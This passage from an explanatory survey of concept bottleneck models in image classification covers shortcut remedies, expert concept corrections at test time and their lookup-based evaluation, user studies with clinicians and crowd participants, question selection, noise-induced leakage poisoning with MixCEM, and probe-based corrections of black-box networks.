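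Changes designed to fool a model are a harder test than random noise. The tiny alterations that fooled Opsahl and Antun's plain bottleneck left its yes-or-no concept predictions unchanged, so an expert checking them would have found nothing wrong. A hard bottleneck would have blocked those attacks, but an attacker could still try to flip the concept predictions.

### Remedies that need no concepts

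A developer worried about misleading backgrounds can also use a model without concepts. The simplest one in these experiments was zero-shot CLIP, which cannot learn a false link from the training images because it does not train on them. It was 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the three bottlenecks on MetaShift with changed settings. On Waterbirds it was 15 to 29 points more accurate, although its accuracy was only 61 percent.

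It also accounts for much of what Choi and colleagues' repair method achieved. The method takes the labels it needs for the test images from zero-shot CLIP or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. After repair, the three bottlenecks scored between 60.7 and 62.7 percent on Waterbirds and about 94 percent on MetaShift, almost exactly matching zero-shot CLIP. When a bottleneck was already more accurate than the black boxes, using their labels lowered its accuracy. The bottleneck with unnamed concepts fell from 89.8 to 85.1 percent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 95.0 to 92.5 percent on Camelyon17.

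The repaired model's explanations also need careful interpretation. On Waterbirds, the model now used land-related concepts as evidence for a waterbird. It had only reversed its shortcut and would probably fail on waterbirds in their normal surroundings, although Choi and colleagues present the change as a successful adaptation to the test data. More promisingly, the method also added five new concepts, and an automatic labelling tool identified three of them as feathers, wings and beak.

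Other remedies change how a black box trains. If developers know the shortcut, they can rebalance or alter the training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If they don't know it, they can use methods such as JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a network once, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong, assuming that the shortcut failed on those examples. In slides about CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra write that it can outperform JTT and a similar method called LfF, but their main results compare CBDebug only with other treatments of the same bottlenecks. Network design can also help. Alshami and colleagues' masks helped on TravelingBirds without concept labels.

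Enouen and Galhotra argue that feedback on concepts gives an expert more control than automatic methods do. An expert may want the model to keep using a background clue that will remain reliable in practice, and JTT offers no way to specify this. But most of CBDebug's gain on Waterbirds came from reweighting the training images, and a black box can train on reweighted images too. A linear probe trained with CBDebug's weights would show whether the final model needs a bottleneck, or whether the concepts are useful mainly for choosing which images to emphasise.

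## Experts correcting concepts at test time

The models in the experiments so far received no corrections, but a concept bottleneck model can be corrected while it is in use. If it misses a bone spur, a radiologist can enter the right value, and the software recalculates the severity grade. Corrections have produced some of the largest accuracy gains in this literature, but in most of those experiments they came from a program that looked up the right values, not from experts.

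### How a correction changes the answer

The knee x-rays are the simpler case, because their concepts are numbers on a scale. The large image network estimates all ten concepts, and the expert's value replaces one of the estimates. The small second network, *f*, then computes a new grade from the ten values, and the image network does not have to run again.

In the bird task, the joint and sequential models need the expert's yes-or-no answers converted to logits, because their final layer takes logits as input. Probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 correspond to infinite logits, so Koh and colleagues substitute finite values based on the logits that the network produced for that concept on the training photographs. "Yes" becomes the 95th percentile of those logits and "no" becomes the 5th. The independent model can use 1 and 0 directly, because its final layer learned from true yes-or-no values.

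Suppose a model has to choose between a crow and a cormorant, using only two concepts. The photograph shows a crow, but the network wrongly detects a hooked bill. Its logits are 3 for "black wing" and 2 for "hooked bill", and the learned weights give these totals:

$$\text{crow}=1.0\times 3-0.5\times 2=2.0,\qquad \text{cormorant}=0.8\times 3+0.7\times 2=3.8$$

The model predicts a cormorant. An expert then answers that the bill is not hooked. If the 5th percentile for "hooked bill" is −4, the totals become

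$$\text{crow}=1.0\times 3-0.5\times(-4)=5.0,\qquad \text{cormorant}=0.8\times 3+0.7\times(-4)=-0.4$$

and the prediction changes to a crow. In the actual experiments, one question covers a whole group of concepts. The expert names the bill shape once, and the software sets the logits for every bill shape on the list.

The percentile rule works poorly for rare concepts. Some of the 112 bird concepts may hold for only ten of the 200 species, or about 5 percent of the photographs. If the network ranks the photographs correctly, the 95th percentile for such a concept falls at the boundary between birds that have it and birds that lack it. The rule then turns an expert's firm "yes" into a borderline logit.

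Koh and colleagues also suspected that the rule was limiting how much corrections helped. They trained a joint model whose final layer takes probabilities, so a "yes" can be entered as 1. Corrections helped this model more, but without them it misidentified 22.4 percent of the birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the ordinary joint model.

### Large gains from true concept values

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues set the order of corrections in advance. They corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in the validation data and ranked them by how much the predicted grades improved. Correcting the top two cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That reduction is several times the 0.023 by which the bottleneck beat the standard model without corrections.

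When all ten concepts were corrected, the independent bottleneck had the lowest error of the three bottlenecks, although its error was slightly the highest without corrections. Its second part had been trained on true concept values, so corrected values resembled its training data. In the other two designs, the second part adapts to flaws in the estimates. If the network always estimated bone spurs at half their true size, the second part would learn to double their weight, and a radiologist's correct value would then count twice as much as it should.

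Corrections can even make a model less accurate. A joint knee model with a concept weight of only 0.01 did slightly worse when true values replaced all its concept estimates. Its middle layer no longer matched the named concepts well, so the true values were the wrong kind of input. Replacing the small second network with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, even though accuracy beforehand was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's unaided accuracy how well it will respond to an expert's corrections.

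Corrections also raised accuracy substantially on the bird photographs, but only once they covered several groups of concepts. The program chose the groups at random, so many of them probably had little relevance to the bird in the picture. As with the knees, the independent model gained more than the other two.

### What the lookup gives away

On CUB, the program took its answers from the majority vote for each species, and the full list of answers is enough to identify the species. Opsahl and Antun trained a simple classifier on the true concepts alone, and it identified every test bird correctly. Once a program has corrected all 112 concepts, the test mostly measures how well the final layer matches each list of concepts to its species.

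A few answers reveal a lot about the species. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a question about belly colour, with 15 options, can supply up to 3.9 bits. Descriptions of individual photographs carry much less information, as Saralajew and colleagues found with the crowd workers' original labels.

Koh and colleagues used the dataset's record of which parts of the bird are visible, and had the program enter "absent" for every concept about a hidden part. This withholds the species' true values for those parts, but it also gives the model some false values. They still call the results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

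The knee lookup is closer to consulting a real reader, since a single radiologist scored eight of the ten concepts. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only studies with people could establish this. Here too, zeros stand in for missing scores, so for a patient who never developed arthritis, the program "corrects" those eight concepts to zero. This reveals something about the patient's later history that a radiologist could not see in the x-ray. How much this distorts the results depends on which concepts are corrected first.

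### Answers from people who are unsure

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested how corrections work when the person giving them is unsure. They first added artificial uncertainty to the true concept labels for handwritten digits and chest x-rays. Even mild uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained only on definite labels. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

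They then used the confidence ratings in CUB, whose annotators had marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The software has to convert "probably" into a number and divide the remaining probability among the other answers. A worker who marks a bill as "probably" dagger-shaped may be torn between that and one similar shape, or may have no idea at all. Spreading the remaining probability over every possible shape made corrections considerably less useful. Accuracy was also markedly higher when the software used average answers for the species instead of one person's answers for the photograph, which is direct evidence that species-level labels inflate the results of these tests.

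Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people online. Each described two birds on all 28 attribute groups and gave a probability for every option that seemed plausible, which produced 4,984 answers. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually misclassified. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Some of their answers corrected a wrong species prediction, but others made a correct prediction wrong. The participants were not bird experts, and the models were concept embedding models, so a birder using a strict bottleneck might do better.

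A model that follows good corrections closely also follows bad ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* found that the designs that gained more from correct values also lost more when every value was wrong. Koh and colleagues' sequential bird model got only 3.4 percent of its concepts wrong, measured against the majority vote, so a person who replaced every estimate would increase the number of errors if they were wrong more often than that. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by training a model to learn when to leave a concept to an expert who makes mistakes.

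### Studies with real users

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images with help from a bottleneck model. Seven of them made a total of 93 corrections, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The clinicians who made corrections were 78.6 percent accurate, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

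The corrections often made the concept list more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the clinicians and the model gave weight to different concepts. An expert naturally corrects the features that matter most to a dermatologist, and these may have little influence on the model's answer.

In Furby and colleagues' other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model suggested moves. People who made corrections agreed with the model's suggestions more often, but their play was not significantly more accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that making corrections can lead people to trust a model too much.

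*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger studies, with 705 people in all. Some groups had no help, and others saw only the model's answer. One task was to spot fraudulent emails and the other was to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts in each task and was right on 80 percent of the items. The participants always made the decisions themselves, and the table gives the percentage that were correct.

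| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Its answer and concepts that people could correct | 83 | 83 |

The three groups that had help did not differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, though, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone.

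People mostly used corrections as designers intend, changing 33 percent of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5 percent of the right ones. Participants got 88 percent of the sparrows right when they had corrected something and 79 percent when they had not. Corrections made no difference on emails. Email concepts such as "time pressure" depend partly on judgement, whereas a striped chest is easy to see. The researchers had also picked sparrow photographs that showed all six features and had checked the labels by hand, so conditions were favourable.

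About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86 percent, compared with 79 percent for people who saw only the model's answer, a difference that is barely statistically significant. People who make corrections may be more careful, which would produce the same difference. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding people who made no corrections did not improve the email results.

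### Which concept to ask about

An expert with little time should not have to check 28 groups of concepts. A useful question is about a concept that the network is unsure of and that could change the answer. In the crow example, asking about the wings would not have helped. If the expert had said they were not black, that logit would also have been set to about −4, but the cormorant would still have scored higher, at −1.8 against −5.0.

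*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) combines these two criteria in a rule for choosing the next question. With five questions per case, the model was 5 to 10 percent more accurate than competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knees. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Shin, Jo and colleagues found that a well-informed choice can cut the error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections. The benefit varied considerably with how finely the corrections were divided. Shin, Jo and colleagues also warn that flaws in common practice could make corrections unreliable or unfair.

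Shen and colleagues choose questions using small decision trees trained to imitate a bottleneck's final step. For each photograph, their method finds the branch whose contribution varies most between species and asks about the concepts on it (at most three). On TravelingBirds, the trees needed seven of these steps to match the accuracy that the original linear layer reached after 30. Better questions may explain only part of this difference, because the trees also accept yes-or-no answers, while the linear layer relies on percentiles.

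They also tried the method on news articles and restaurant reviews. One reviewer praised the food and service but wished the music had been quieter. The model predicted five stars instead of four, largely because it wrongly detected the concept "customer expectations" in the review. Of the methods tested, only theirs picked out that concept for checking, and one step corrected the rating. But the researchers tested only texts that the model had got wrong, so the results don't show how often the same checks would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

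Other researchers try to apply each correction more widely. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores an expert's corrections and applies them to later cases, so the expert does not have to fix the same mistake repeatedly. Marcou and colleagues use a correction to update related concepts in the same photograph. Their model learns how strongly the concepts' logits vary together. If the logit for underparts colour usually changes half as much as the logit for breast colour, raising the breast logit by 4 also raises the underparts logit by 2.

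### Leakage poisoning

If a model has a side channel, that channel may carry misleading information when an image is unlike the training data, and correcting the concepts does not remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They tested for it by adding random black and white specks to test images, while keeping the images readable to an expert.

Correcting concepts may not fix a concept embedding model's errors on noisy images, because the model represents each concept by a vector computed from the image. Suppose the vector for a black wing is normally close to (4, 1), but the network computes (1, −6) from a speckled photograph. An expert who confirms that the wing is black sets the concept's probability to 1, but the model then uses (1, −6) in full. In the experiments, these models remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones even with every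 concept corrected.

Once all their concepts were corrected, plain bottlenecks were equally accurate on clean and noisy images. They had to be, because the final layer then receives the same numbers for both and no longer uses the photograph. This depends on the expert identifying the concepts correctly despite the noise, which a program that looks up labels can always do.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM to keep a side channel for familiar images and shut it off for strange ones. Each concept has two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the network computes an adjustment *r*(*x*) to each from the image. The vector that the model uses is

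$$\mathbf c=\bar{\mathbf c}+\big(1-H(\hat p)\big)\,r(x)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf c}$ is the fixed vector and $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the network's own estimate that the concept is present. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the estimate is 99 percent, about 92 percent of the adjustment gets through. At 90 percent it is 53 percent, and at an even 50 percent none of it does. Noisy images make the network less certain, so the model falls back on its fixed vectors, and an expert's correction then has much the same effect as in a plain bottleneck.

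To prepare the model for expert corrections, training drops adjustments at random and penalizes wrong answers made using only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. After training, a further step calibrates the concept estimates to better reflect how often the network is right.

With corrections, MixCEM did better on noisy images than the other models with side channels. The largest improvements, on the animal task with nine concepts, were about 48 percent over the concept embedding model and 41 percent over IntCEM, a version trained to respond to corrections. With every concept corrected, MixCEM also beat an estimate of the best accuracy possible from those nine concepts alone, so the side channel was still helping. MixCEM kept its advantage on blurred, shrunken and distorted images. On TravelingBirds with the short concept list, fully corrected MixCEM beat IntCEM's accuracy by more than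 ten points after the backgrounds changed.

Without an expert, noise still greatly reduces accuracy. With 5 percent of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy on birds with 22 concepts fell to 29.7 percent, from 74.5 percent on clean photographs. The concept embedding model scored 24.1 percent with the same noise. MixCEM's design also depends on the network becoming less certain when something is wrong, because a network that is confidently mistaken would let the whole adjustment through.

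Training matters as much as design in Marcou and colleagues' model, which updates its side channel when an expert corrects a concept. With the short list of 22 concepts, its accuracy on clean bird photographs passed 90 percent once all the concepts were correct, above the 85 percent that a linear classifier gets from those concepts alone. When they enlarged the side channel to 500 units and removed the part of training that rewards right answers after a correction, correcting concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy.

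### Correcting a black box

For a fairer comparison, the black box should get an expert's help too. In the method that Laguna and colleagues devised for this, a small model, called a probe, first learns to read the concepts from one of the black box's inner layers. When a doctor enters concept values *c*′, the software looks for new activations *z*′ that lie close to the original activations *z* but from which the probe *q* reads the doctor's values:

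$$\min_{z'}\;\lambda\,L\big(q(z'),c'\big)+d(z,z')$$

Here *L* measures disagreement with the doctor, *d* is the distance from the original activations, and λ balances the two. If the doctor reports fluid in the lungs, for instance, the software shifts the activations just far enough for the probe to detect it. The remaining layers then compute a new answer from the shifted activations, *z*′.

Editing an ordinary black box's activations to reflect an expert's corrections worked on animal photographs but did not help on chest x-rays. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the later layers to give the right answer from edited activations. The fine-tuned black boxes responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did on both tasks. On the chest x-rays, they also scored higher before any correction (0.808 against 0.765).

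On synthetic data that matched its structure, the bottleneck responded to corrections far better than an ordinary black box and about as well as a fine-tuned one. When the synthetic concepts were incomplete, the black boxes were more accurate. The ability to use an expert's corrections is therefore not unique to bottlenecks. Corrections are still cleaner in a strict bottleneck, because the edit to a black box is as small as possible and may leave other traces of the mistake in place.

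### Asking for the answer itself

The chest x-ray task is to decide whether the image shows any finding, and the concepts are 13 other labels from the radiologist's report, most of them specific findings. A radiologist who filled in all 13 would already have almost completed the task. Laguna and colleagues accept that a specialist could overrule the model, but argue that concepts are still worth asking about when they are linked to the outcome in a complicated way that the specialist may not know.

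That argument does not fit the knee x-rays well, because radiologists assign the grade from the same features that serve as concepts. Looking up the grade itself would cut the error to zero with one query, whereas looking up two concepts leaves it at about 0.3. Looking up the grade would be a worthless test because the answer always agrees with the dataset, but looking up concepts has the same unfair advantage. A better experiment would have the same radiologists grade some x-rays directly and correct concepts on others, then compare the errors and the time taken.

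Bird identification suits corrections better. Koh and colleagues point out that some people can see the colour of a wing but cannot name the species. The participants in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow task were in roughly this position. Working alone, they were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but most could presumably tell whether a chest was striped. An experienced birder could name the sparrow at once and would have little need for questions about its chest.
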